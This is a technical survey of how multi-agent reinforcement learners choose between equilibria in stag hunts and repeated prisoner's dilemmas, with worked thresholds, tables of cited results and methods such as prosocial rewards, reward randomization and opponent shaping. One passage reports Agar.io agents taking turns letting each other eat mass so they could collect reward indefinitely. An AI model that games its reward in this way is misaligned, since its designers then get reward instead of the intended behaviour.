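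| Learning rule | Share of starts that end at stag | Result from starts of 0.95 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 16.7% | Hare |
| Direct policy gradient | 22.2% | Hare |
| Replicator dynamic | 26.4% | Stag |
| Softmax policy gradient | About 30% | Stag |

The last two rules do better because under them an agent that is nearly certain of its action changes slowly. An agent that starts by hunting stag 95% of the time keeps doing so long enough for its reluctant partner to start hunting stag too. The same slowness can lead both agents to hunt hare when the nearly certain agent is a hare hunter. This happens less often because a reluctant agent's probability of hunting stag can be well below 2/3 without being close to 0, whereas an eager agent's must be between 2/3 and 1.

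Panageas and Piliouras propose judging a game by its average result over all starting points, instead of by its best or worst equilibrium. For replicator learners in the running example, this average is about 2.53 per agent, much closer to the payoff of 2 from hunting hare than to the payoff of 4 from hunting stag.

The average depends heavily on the assumption that all starting points are equally likely. When both agents start with the same probability of hunting stag, all four rules lead them to stag if that probability is above 2/3 and to hare if it is below. A network with small random weights typically gives its actions similar probabilities, so two new agents start near one half each and would almost always end up hunting hare in the running game. Risk dominance therefore predicts these learners well, since it selects the best response to an opponent who chooses between stag and hare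 by a fair coin flip.

The size of the learning steps can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where retaliating and always defecting can form a stag hunt between policies. For a range of discount factors, the basin of attraction of mutual retaliation covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points. This basin can be larger when agents revise their estimates gradually instead of replacing them, if they also give enough weight to future rewards and rarely explore.

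### When hunting alone is very costly

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a bound on how often policy gradient finds the stag. In the notation used for the threshold formula, suppose that $R - T = ε(P - S)$ for some ε between 0 and 1. A small ε means that an agent loses far more by hunting stag alone than by hunting hare while its partner hunts stag. Theorem 1 says that if both starting probabilities are uniformly random, the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is at most

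$$\frac{2ε + ε^2}{1 + 2ε + ε^2}.$$

In the running game ε is 1/2, so the bound is 5/9, while the exact share for direct policy gradient is 2/9. The bound is loose because it equals $1 - (p^*)^2$, the chance that the agents do not both start below the threshold. It therefore counts every pair with one agent above the threshold and one below as reaching the stag equilibrium.

The argument about the sum of the probabilities gives the exact share for any threshold $p^*$ of at least 1/2. The boundary is $x + y = 2p^*$, and the triangle beyond it has area $2(1-p^*)^2$. Tang and colleagues ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, on four stag hunts that differed only in the payoff of a lone stag hunter. The other payoffs were 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare alone and 1 for hunting hare together.

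| Payoff of a lone stag hunter | Threshold $p^*$ | Bound from Theorem 1 | Exact share, direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

With ten random seeds per game, PPO rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and it did so less often as the penalty for hunting alone grew. This matches the trend predicted by the calculation, although ten runs are too few to measure probabilities this small, and PPO's updates differ from the direct gradient. In the last game, someone who kept restarting direct policy gradient until it reached the stag equilibrium would need about 5,200 attempts on average, while the bound alone would allow an average as low as about 51.

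These early runs became a standard example of policy gradient failing to cooperate, but the payoffs are extreme. An agent loses 101 by hunting stag alone and only 1 by hunting hare while its partner hunts stag, so it should hunt stag only if it is 99% sure that its partner will too. It can't be that sure of a newly trained partner. The learners missed the better equilibrium, but they responded sensibly to the partners they had.

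### Rare mistakes and the long run

In the models so far, agents that reach an equilibrium stay there. If agents keep making occasional mistakes, no equilibrium lasts forever, so the question becomes where they spend most of their time. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob answered this in 1993, as did Peyton Young in a separate paper. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if agents still spend a substantial share of their time there as the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

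Suppose $N$ agents play the running game against one another. In each round, every agent plays the best response to the others' actions in the previous round, except that with a small probability it does the opposite. If everyone is hunting hare, the others switch to stag only once about two thirds of the group are hunting stag, so about $2N/3$ agents have to make a mistake in the same round. If everyone is hunting stag, about $N/3$ simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the group to hare. When mistakes are rare, a switch from hare to stag is therefore far less likely than the reverse, so hare is the only stochastically stable equilibrium. In Young's version, agents respond to a sample of remembered past play, and mistakes have to fill about two thirds of the sample to cause a switch to stag, but only about a third to cause a switch to hare.

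How long the long run takes depends on the size of the group and the rate of mistakes:

| Group | Chance of a mistake | Rounds before stag collapses | Rounds before hare collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 agents | 10% | About 20 | About 330,000 |
| 30 agents | 1% | About 4 trillion | Over $10^{34}$ |

In the small, error-prone group, stag hunting only briefly interrupts hare hunting. The larger, less error-prone group of thirty programs would take over a century to stop hunting stag, even at a thousand rounds per second, so nobody would see the predicted long-run outcome. In practice, the group's starting point would decide the outcome.

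The result also depends on whether agents make mistakes more often in some situations than in others. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that suitable differences in mistake rates can make any strict equilibrium the stable one. For example, suppose hare hunters are dissatisfied and try the other action 10% of the time, while stag hunters do so only 1% of the time. The $2N/3$ mistakes needed to leave hare then have a probability of roughly $0.1^{2N/3}$, and the $N/3$ needed to leave stag have a probability of roughly $0.01^{N/3}$. The two are equal, so hare no longer has an advantage.

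Unlike Young's agents, reinforcement learners don't usually compute best responses. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) analyses learners that make an action more likely each time they choose it, by an amount that depends on the reward, and that occasionally pick an action at random. Chasparis had earlier shown that in coordination games a simpler version of these learners spends its time at pure equilibria in the long run, but not how it divides that time between them. The theorem that hare is selected applies to agents that best-respond with mistakes, so the same outcome can't be assumed for every learner that explores.

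*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploration during training pushes ordinary learners from stag to hare, because a learner cannot distinguish a partner's experiments from a real change of policy. This can happen when the partner's chance of hunting stag is close to 2/3, the threshold below which hare is the better reply. But in the running game, a partner that has settled on stag and picks a random action 20% of the time still hunts stag 90% of the time. It would have to explore in more than two thirds of rounds before hare became the better reply. The paper's tests fit this calculation better than its claim that cooperation is "exponentially unstable". In one test, ordinary learners with no risk aversion kept hunting stag more than 90% of the time with partner noise of 40%.

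In another of their tests, PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time. Its partner did not learn and drew a new random strategy at every step, which favoured neither action on average. With the paper's example payoffs of 5 for hunting stag together, 2 for hare and −5 for hunting stag alone, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it with probability above 0.7. If the test used these payoffs, PPO should have learned to hunt hare. The 63% therefore measures how a noisy learner responds to a noisy partner, and is only weak evidence of which equilibrium two learners would choose.

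### Stag hunts in larger environments

In a gridworld, where agents move across a simulated grid of squares, two hunters who both choose the stag still have to find it and arrive together. Tang and colleagues tested two gridworlds and a version of Agar.io, an online game in which players' cells grow by eating smaller ones. All three have a risky cooperative equilibrium and a safer uncooperative one. Standard policy gradient failed to find the cooperative strategies in any of them, even with advanced exploration techniques.

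Complexity adds a reason to choose hare that the matrix leaves out. Suppose that in the running game a joint hunt succeeds only with probability $s$, and that a failed hunt pays nothing. Hunting stag is then worth $4sp$ on average, while hare is still worth $2 + p$. The threshold rises from 2/3 to

$$p^* = \frac{2}{4s - 1}.$$

If 90% of joint hunts succeed, the threshold is 77%. If 75% succeed, it reaches 100%, and at lower success rates hare is the better choice even if the partner is certain to join in. Two beginners who both want to hunt stag will probably fail far more than a quarter of the time. They learn to catch hares first because hares take less skill, and by the time they could hunt stag together, neither tries to. Once trained, the agents may be playing a stag hunt with a moderate threshold, but they did most of their learning in a game where hare was dominant.

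*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard a joint skill can be to find. In one test, two simulated cooks stand on opposite sides of a counter and can make soup only by working together. The agents received small rewards for steps such as picking up an onion, but only four of 25 pairs trained with ordinary PPO learned to deliver soup with any regularity, and the median pair scored zero. This environment has no equivalent of the hare, so distrust can't explain their failure. In an easier task, where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, all 25 runs succeeded.

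### Recent experiments that reached the stag

Some recent learners do hunt stag, and the payoffs explain much of the difference. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) compared several algorithms on a stag hunt that pays 5 each for hunting stag together, 3 to a lone hare hunter, 2 each for hunting hare together and 0 to a lone stag hunter. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) paired two Q-learners in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order. In both games the threshold is 1/2, so neither action is risk-dominant.

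| Study | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Evolution strategy | Stag in all 30 runs |
| Shi and colleagues | Deep policy gradient | Stag in all 30 runs |
| Shi and colleagues | Optimistic gradient | Stag in 60% of runs |
| Shi and colleagues | Fictitious play | Stag in 47% of runs |
| Shi and colleagues | Policy-space response oracles | Stag in 23% of runs |
| Waldner and colleagues | Q-learners without memory | Hare |
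| Waldner and colleagues | Q-learners that remember two rounds | Even mix of stag and hare |

An evolution strategy tries many small random changes to a policy and moves the policy towards those that score well. Policy-space response oracles build a set of strategies by repeatedly adding a best response to the existing ones.

With a threshold of 1/2, the payoff differences are the same size in both directions. A rule that responds only to these differences, and starts with no bias towards either action, should reach stag half the time. Shi and colleagues gave the optimistic learners small random starting parameters, which would normally put their probabilities close to one half, at the boundary between the basins. These learners reached stag in 60% of runs and fictitious play did in 47%, about what coin tosses would produce in 30 runs. The same learners, started at the same point in the running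 game, should nearly always hunt hare.

The perfect scores need another explanation. Shi and colleagues added a control layer to their evolution strategy to stabilise learning, but this layer isn't the cause, because a version without it also reached stag every time. They suspect that this game suited the deep policy gradient, which succeeded only half the time in another coordination game. The way these two algorithms explore, or the way they respond to the absolute size of a payoff, may favour stag. The experiment used a single set of payoffs, so it is unclear whether this tendency would persist at a threshold of 2/3.

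Starting points also matter in the experiments by Shcherbinin and colleagues, who ran ordinary policy gradient from a grid of 441 pairs of starting probabilities and reached stag from 27.0% of them. Their agents used the softmax form, which reaches stag from about 30% of starts in the running game, but the similarity means little unless the two games have similar thresholds. Because the grid covers the full range of probabilities, it includes many starts that favour stag but that a newly initialised network would rarely have.

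The Q-learners' behavior is harder to explain, since an unbiased rule should not have chosen hare consistently at this threshold. One plausible cause is that a Q-learner updates its estimate only for the action it takes. An agent that tries stag a few times with a partner that plays hare records a low value for stag and stops choosing it, so its estimate stays low even if the partner later switches to stag. Hare yields at least 1 every time, so a few unlucky rounds are less likely to make a learner abandon it.

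The even mix among Q-learners with memory may come from a tie-breaking rule, though it resembles the game's mixed equilibrium, where both hunt stag with probability 1/2. Waldner and colleagues programmed their agents to choose almost at random whenever the estimated values of the two actions were within 0.1 of each other. These agents valued both actions equally, and two learners with no preference would produce the same even mix.

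The same Q-learners did hunt stag when Waldner and colleagues paired them with a fixed agent that knew the payoffs and assumed its partner would play the best response to whatever it chose. On that assumption, stag is worth 3 and hare 1, so the fixed agent always hunted stag, and the Q-learners learned to join it.

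## What makes learners more likely to settle on the stag?

Two learners that start near even odds in the running game end up hunting hare, because even odds are below the threshold of 2/3. An outsider could change the game with payments or contracts. A designer can instead change how the agents learn, which requires no budget or enforcer.

### Rewarding an agent for its partner's success

One method is to train an agent partly on its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such an agent prosocial and give it the utility

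$$U_i = (1-α)R_i + αR_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward and $R_j$ is its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1/2 values both rewards equally.

In the running game, this changes only the outcomes in which the agents choose differently. A lone stag hunter gets nothing itself but values its partner's 3 at 3α. A lone hare hunter values its own 3 at only 3(1 − α). If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag now beats hare by $3p - 2 + 3α$, so the threshold is

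$$p^* = \tfrac{2}{3} - α.$$

At α = 1/6 the threshold is 1/2, and neither action is risk-dominant. At α = 1/2 the threshold falls to 1/6, so stag is risk-dominant by a wide margin. Hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to stag on its own would value the result at 1.5 instead of 2.

If only one agent is prosocial, its partner still has a threshold of 2/3, but learning can still bring both agents to stag. Suppose both start at 1/2 and only agent A has α = 1/2. Stag beats hare by 1 for A and loses by 0.5 for B, so under direct policy gradient A's probability of hunting stag at first rises twice as fast as B's falls. A's probability passes 2/3 long before B's has fallen to A's threshold of 1/6, after which stag is better for both.

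Under this learning rule, the agents reach stag if their starting probabilities add up to more than 4/3 minus the sum of their α values. The table shows how often this happens when the starting probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed.

| α | Threshold of a prosocial agent | Reach stag, one agent prosocial | Reach stag, both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 22% | 22% |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 35% | 50% |
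| 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 78% |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 65% | 94% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that giving one agent a large enough α makes stag the only stable outcome of any two-player stag hunt. In the running game, α must be above 2/3, meaning the agent values its partner's reward more than twice as much as its own. They mostly avoid values above 1/2, because an agent with so high an α may give up more than its partner gains. In their simulations of a two-action stag hunt, having one agent with α = 1/2 helped almost as much as having two.

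### Why one prosocial agent may not be enough

In larger groups, the effect of a prosocial agent depends on who interacts with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play stag hunts on a network, where each agent chose one action to use with all its neighbours. In a star network, where the other four agents play only with the central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When all five played with each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. The running game shows why, since a selfish agent with one neighbour hunting stag and three hunting hare faces stag hunters only 25% of the time, far below the 2/3 needed to make stag its better choice.

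The same paper also tests a weakest-link game in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each player receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus the player's own effort. Even with a high multiplier and five prosocial agents, the group coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium.

A calculation with a multiplier of 2 suggests why. A selfish player should add a unit of effort if there is more than a 50% chance that all four others will do the same. If it gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, the extra unit subtracts 0.6 instead of 1 from the total it is maximizing, and the required chance falls to 30%. But any one of the four can still waste the effort by holding back, so if they choose independently, each has to be about 74% likely to add the unit, compared with 84% when the player is selfish.

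Prosocial rewards also help only if agents discover the cooperative behaviour. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's gridworlds, the stag chases the nearest agent and hurts any agent that meets it alone. During early random exploration, the chased agent usually bumps into the stag while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Making both agents prosocial works better here, because each then has a reason to protect the other. In another gridworld, agents earn more by letting plants ripen before picking them. Random movement often leads an agent to a ripe plant, and one prosocial agent was enough to help.

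### Training on different payoffs

A designer who controls both agents during training doesn't have to train them on the game's real payoffs. Tang and colleagues developed a method called reward randomization:

1. Draw a number of random payoff tables and train a pair of agents on each.
2. Have every trained pair play the original game, and keep the pair that earns the most.
3. Train this pair further on the original payoffs, a step called fine-tuning.

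Fine-tuning does not undo cooperation in the stag hunt, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium.

Tang and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that if each payoff is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, $N$ tables produce at least one stag-hunting pair with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$, which is 99.4% for ten tables. The exact figure for direct policy gradient is slightly lower. Stag is dominant in a quarter of random tables. In another quarter, hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, and by symmetry half of the pairs trained on these tables end at stag. Each table therefore produces a stag-hunting pair with probability 37.5%, not the 40% the theorem implies, and ten tables produce at least one with probability 99.1%.

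The correction makes little practical difference, because neither figure depends on how dangerous it is to hunt alone in the real game. When a lone stag hunter loses 100, restarting direct policy gradient until it finds the stag takes about 5,200 attempts on average, while reward randomization takes fewer than three tables.

In larger games, Tang and colleagues randomize the rewards for a few kinds of events. In their gridworld Monster-Hunt, two agents get 5 each for catching a monster together, while a single agent gets 2 for eating an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. Some pairs trained with no reward for apples learned to stand on the same square and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning, the agents met first and then chased it together. They earned more than agents trained with ordinary policy gradient, a shared reward, or several methods that encourage exploration.

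The results in the online game Agar.io are harder to interpret. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, reward randomization with fine-tuning earned an average of 8.9, against 3.3 for a population of ordinary learners. But much of the gain came from agents taking turns letting each other eat part of their mass. Eating earned a reward, so they could keep collecting rewards this way indefinitely. With a penalty for lost mass, the gap was much smaller, 4.3 against 3.8.

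### Giving more weight to good outcomes

Hunting stag yields 4 or 0, while hunting hare yields 3 or 2. An agent that gives extra weight to good outcomes will therefore find stag more attractive. Mohammadi and colleagues model this with the entropic risk measure, which values an uncertain reward $R$ at

$$\frac{1}{β}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{βR}\right].$$

Against a partner who flips a fair coin, a risk-seeking agent with β = 1 values stag at 3.3 and hare at 2.6, while a risk-averse agent with β = −1 values them at 0.7 and 2.4. The threshold in the running game is

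$$p^* = \frac{e^{2β} - 1}{(e^{4β} - e^{3β}) + (e^{2β} - 1)}.$$

| β | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $p^*$ | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Mohammadi and colleagues study large populations in which agents revise their actions one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that in games like this one, as mistakes become rare, the population spends almost all its time at the stag equilibrium if β is above a single cutoff, and at the hare equilibrium if β is below it. In the running game, the cutoff is about 0.28 if all mistakes are equally likely. It is about 0.42 if mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely, as under the logit choice rule.

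The right β depends on the reward units. If every payoff in the running game were ten times as large, the first cutoff would fall to 0.028. Risk attitude doesn't matter in some coordination games. If hunting stag alone gave at least as large a reward as hunting hare alone, stag would have both the better equilibrium and the better worst case, and the population would settle on it for any β.

These results suggest that training agents to be cautious about their partners can make them less likely to cooperate. Ganguly and colleagues likewise argue that hedging against an unpredictable partner penalizes the cooperative action, because its payoff varies more.

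A permanent preference for risk could lead an agent to take bad gambles in other situations, so Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, make the preference temporary. Their agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. When choosing actions during training, it adds a bonus that gives more weight to the upper end of the distribution. The bonus shrinks as training continues, so the final policy is based on average returns. These agents learned to coordinate in a stag hunt repeated ten times, and unlike agents in prosocial training, they didn't need access to each other's rewards.

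### Forgiving bad results

A lenient learner ignores some of the early failures that lead an ordinary learner to give up on stag. In one version, it tries an action several times and learns only from the highest reward. If it keeps the best of $k$ results in the running game, it favours stag when the chance of at least one success exceeds 2/3:

$$1 - (1-p)^k > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

For $k$ = 1 this is the usual threshold. It falls to 42% for $k$ = 2 and 20% for $k$ = 5, so an agent that keeps the better of two results will favour stag against a partner that flips a coin. A related method, Frequency Maximum Q-learning, gives each action a bonus based on its highest reward so far and how often it has produced that reward. Both methods treat low rewards as a result of poor coordination. If the hunt often fails for other reasons, an agent that remembers only its successes will overestimate the value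 of hunting stag.

An aspiration-based learner compares each reward with its aspiration level, a slowly updated average of its past rewards. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) adds this level to a simpler learner that strengthens each action it takes in proportion to the reward. When a reward falls below the aspiration level, the learner strengthens the action much less, down to a small minimum.

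The simpler learner ends up at hare in the long run if the loss from hunting stag alone is larger than the loss from hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. Chasparis proves that the aspiration-based learner ends up at stag whichever loss is larger. To leave either equilibrium, an agent has to keep repeating an action that pays less than it is used to. The minimum makes this about equally unlikely at both equilibria, however large the loss, so hare loses its advantage. When one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare, they are more likely to move to stag than to hare, because the higher reward at stag strengthens the new action faster.

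Chasparis tested both rules in a stag hunt with a threshold of 3/5. The simpler rule rarely produced joint stag hunting, while under the aspiration-based rule the frequency of joint stag hunting approached 100% as the runs grew longer. The proof assumes that both agents use the rule, that all payoffs are positive and that learning steps are very small. Payoffs can be made positive by adding a constant to all of them, but smaller steps slow down learning.

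*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that agents coordinate better when they learn slowly or make mistakes. It simulated pairs of learners that started out equally likely to choose stag or hare and knew nothing about the payoffs. The pairs settled on stag in about half of the runs at the highest learning rate and in about 90% at a tenth of that rate. Fast learners also coordinated better if they took the opposite of their intended action 20–30% of the time.

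In these simulations, however, the payoff was always 1 for hare and 4 for a successful stag hunt, so the threshold was only 1/4 and stag was the better choice at even odds. The fast learners missed it because they reacted too strongly to a few unlucky rounds, whereas slow learning lets luck average out. In the running game, where hare is better at even odds, slow learning would probably make agents settle on hare more reliably.

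### The cost when partners are unreliable

Agents that have learned to hunt stag depend more on their partners than agents that have learned to hunt hare. Suppose that in the running example each agent's partner takes the wrong action in 30% of rounds. A stag hunter's average payoff falls from 4 to 2.8. A hare hunter's rises from 2 to 2.3, because its partner sometimes hunts stag by mistake. The stag hunter still earns more, and would until the partner's error rate reached 40%.

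*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of risk aversion in a gridworld where agents collect a stag or a hare and then meet to receive their payoffs. Less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team total of nearly 60 per episode. The most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. When the researchers made the partner repeat one fixed action at random moments, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

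Gonzales and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between payoff and robustness. They measure robustness as the share of its original return that an agent keeps, so a stag team that lost nearly two thirds of its return would count as less robust than a hare team that lost nothing, even though the stag team could still earn more. They trained each kind of agent only once, so the exact numbers may depend on chance.

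The second test, in the cooking game Overcooked, gives more support to risk aversion. All the agents had to cooperate to deliver soup, so there was no safe alternative like the hare. With a partner that acted wrongly 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while less risk-averse and risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. Risk aversion seems to have made agents rely less on one partner's habits without making them give up on the joint task. Training agents to be risk-averse can therefore discourage cooperation in one environment and make it more robust in another.

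### When the designer controls only one agent

Prosocial agents are also vulnerable if the game turns out not to be a stag hunt. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a prosocial agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 while its partner gets 5, an outcome the agent values at 5α. If it defects too, both get 1, which it values at 1. It therefore cooperates with a defector whenever α is above 1/5. A selfish partner always defects, so the prosocial agent gets 0 in every round.

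A designer who controls one agent and doesn't know which of the two games it will face therefore has little room in choosing α. With direct policy gradient starting from even odds, a single prosocial agent needs an α above 1/3 to bring a selfish partner to stag, which is high enough for it to be exploited in the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents are prosocial, each needs only a little over 1/6, so values between 1/6 and 1/5 work in the stag hunt without making either agent cooperate with a defector.

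Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that prosociality helps only if the partner adapts. If the partner hunts stag 20% of the time and never learns, an agent with α = 1/2 still hunts stag and averages 0.8, when hunting hare would average 2.2. Adding the partner's reward can also slow learning, because that reward may vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's own actions.

An agent can avoid some of these losses by working out what kind of partner it has. Tang and colleagues trained an agent against a mix of the strategies that reward randomization had discovered, without telling it which one it was facing. In Monster-Hunt, they paired it with partners it had never met. The agent took part in about 21 joint catches per episode with a cooperative partner, but only about 3 with a partner that only ate apples, when it also ate about 14 apples.

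They also tested such an agent in Agar.io with a partner that switched strategy halfway through. When a cooperative partner turned competitive, the agent earned 0.7 in the second half, compared with −0.2 for an agent trained only to cooperate and 0.8 for one trained only to compete. When a competitive partner turned cooperative, it earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the cooperation-only agent and 1.1 for the competition-only agent. Adapting this way takes time, so it cannot help an agent that meets a stranger for a single round.

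## Which equilibria can agents reach when they play repeatedly and adapt to each other?

An agent that plays another only once can't respond to being exploited. If the two will probably meet again, each can make its later actions depend on what the other did earlier. This creates equilibria that a single round doesn't have, including mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. However, there are so many equilibria that knowing them doesn't help much to predict what the agents will do.

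### The folk theorem and grim trigger

Suppose two agents play the running prisoner's dilemma, with a probability δ of another round after each one. Grim trigger is the retaliatory policy that cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. Against a partner that follows it, an agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

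$$\frac{3}{1-δ} \ge 5 + \frac{δ}{1-δ}, \quad \text{that is, when } δ \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The threat is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

The folk theorem is much more general. If δ is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium for any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce, as long as each agent gets more than the 1 per round it can guarantee itself by defecting.

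Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose agent A cooperates in every round, agent B cooperates only in every other round, and any departure from this pattern makes both defect forever. A then averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. A would prefer equal treatment, but 1.5 is still better than the 1 it would get from permanent mutual defection, and neither agent gains by departing if δ is at least 0.85. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", as Dal Bó and Fréchette recall in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016).

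Cooperation also depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they defect in both, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Choosing a strategy is a stag hunt

In the earlier example with δ = 0.6, the choice between grim trigger and always defecting was a stag hunt. The same is true for every δ above 1/2, but the threshold changes. If an agent's partner always defects, grim trigger loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If its partner plays grim trigger, always defecting loses (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) in total. The threshold formula for the stag hunt then gives

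$$p^* = \frac{1-δ}{3δ-1}.$$

| δ | Two grim triggers, each | Defector against grim trigger | Threshold $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 0.06 |

Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, but it is risk-dominant only when δ is above 0.6. At δ = 0.55, an agent should cooperate only if it is at least 69% sure that its partner will play grim trigger.

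Experiments with people suggest that this gap matters. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students each play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, changing partners after every game. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Mutual cooperation is | Games starting in the first 10 rounds of a session | Games starting in rounds 111–120 |
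|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 29% | 5.5% |
| An equilibrium, but not risk-dominant | 31% | 22% |
| An equilibrium and risk-dominant | 47% | 71% |

As subjects gained experience, cooperation fell when it was possible in equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and rose when it was both. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which covers 15 papers and 2,415 subjects, finds the same pattern. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, 56% of subjects cooperated when cooperation was risk-dominant and 16% when it wasn't. But risk dominance did not produce a majority of cooperators in every experiment. Cooperation was high only when the threshold was well below 1/2.

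More players make cooperation riskier, as they do in the ordinary stag hunt. Suppose one defection ruins cooperation for everyone, and cooperating with a single partner is worthwhile if that partner is at least 20% likely to cooperate. With three independent partners, each must then be at least 58% likely to cooperate. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues confirmed in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* that this kind of calculation predicts the long-run behavior of larger groups. The prediction fails when people can talk first. In one version of their experiment, free-form chat raised continuing cooperation from under 1% to 80%, though chat didn't help when cooperation was at best a borderline equilibrium.

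### Why independent learners still defect

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an agent needs only a 6% chance that its partner plays grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile. Two independent learners still usually end up defecting, because they start with random policies that don't reward cooperation as grim trigger does, so neither can learn from the other that cooperating is worthwhile.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, calculate how much reward is enough. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$. The partner cooperates with probability $p$ after the agent cooperates and with probability $q$ after it defects. If the agent cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds, its average payoff is

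$$b\,[\,q + (p-q)x\,] - cx.$$

Cooperating more often therefore raises a learner's payoff only if the partner's reciprocity, $p - q$, exceeds $c/b$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the partner's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection. If $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniformly random, only one partner in eight meets this condition. So most learners start by cooperating less, and when two learners both do this, they typically end up defecting whatever the other does.

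Wolfe and Plotkin found that differences in learning rates can lead large populations to cooperate. They simulated 2,500 learners, each adjusting its strategy to the population as a whole. When all learned at the same rate, everyone ended up always defecting. When the rates varied widely around the same average, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat. This strategy almost always answers cooperation with cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. Slow learners that began highly reciprocal stayed that way while the others stopped forgiving defections, and this eventually gave the others a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting.

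Small random errors in learning also produced cooperation in a large population, but an isolated pair of learners with such errors still defected. Varied learning rates therefore matter more in a marketplace with thousands of agents than between two agents that a developer trains together.

### Learning that takes the other agent's learning into account

If agent A starts to reward cooperation, agent B's next update moves B towards cooperating, which benefits A. An ordinary learner doesn't account for this benefit of reciprocity. Opponent shaping means acting to steer how another agent learns or adapts. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it to deep reinforcement learning in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017).

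Write $θ_1$ and $θ_2$ for the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes $θ_1$ to increase $V_1(θ_1, θ_2)$. A LOLA agent imagines that its opponent is about to take one ordinary learning step of size η, and changes $θ_1$ to increase

$$V_1\bigl(θ_1,\; θ_2 + η\,\nabla_{θ_2} V_2(θ_1, θ_2)\bigr).$$

The opponent's imagined step depends on $θ_1$, so the agent accounts for how its own policy affects what the opponent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the result surprised the researchers, who had seen independently trained agents keep defecting.

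A LOLA agent needs to know its opponent's payoffs and learning rule, and needs either the opponent's policy or an estimate of it. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. This can drive the agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learners would have kept.

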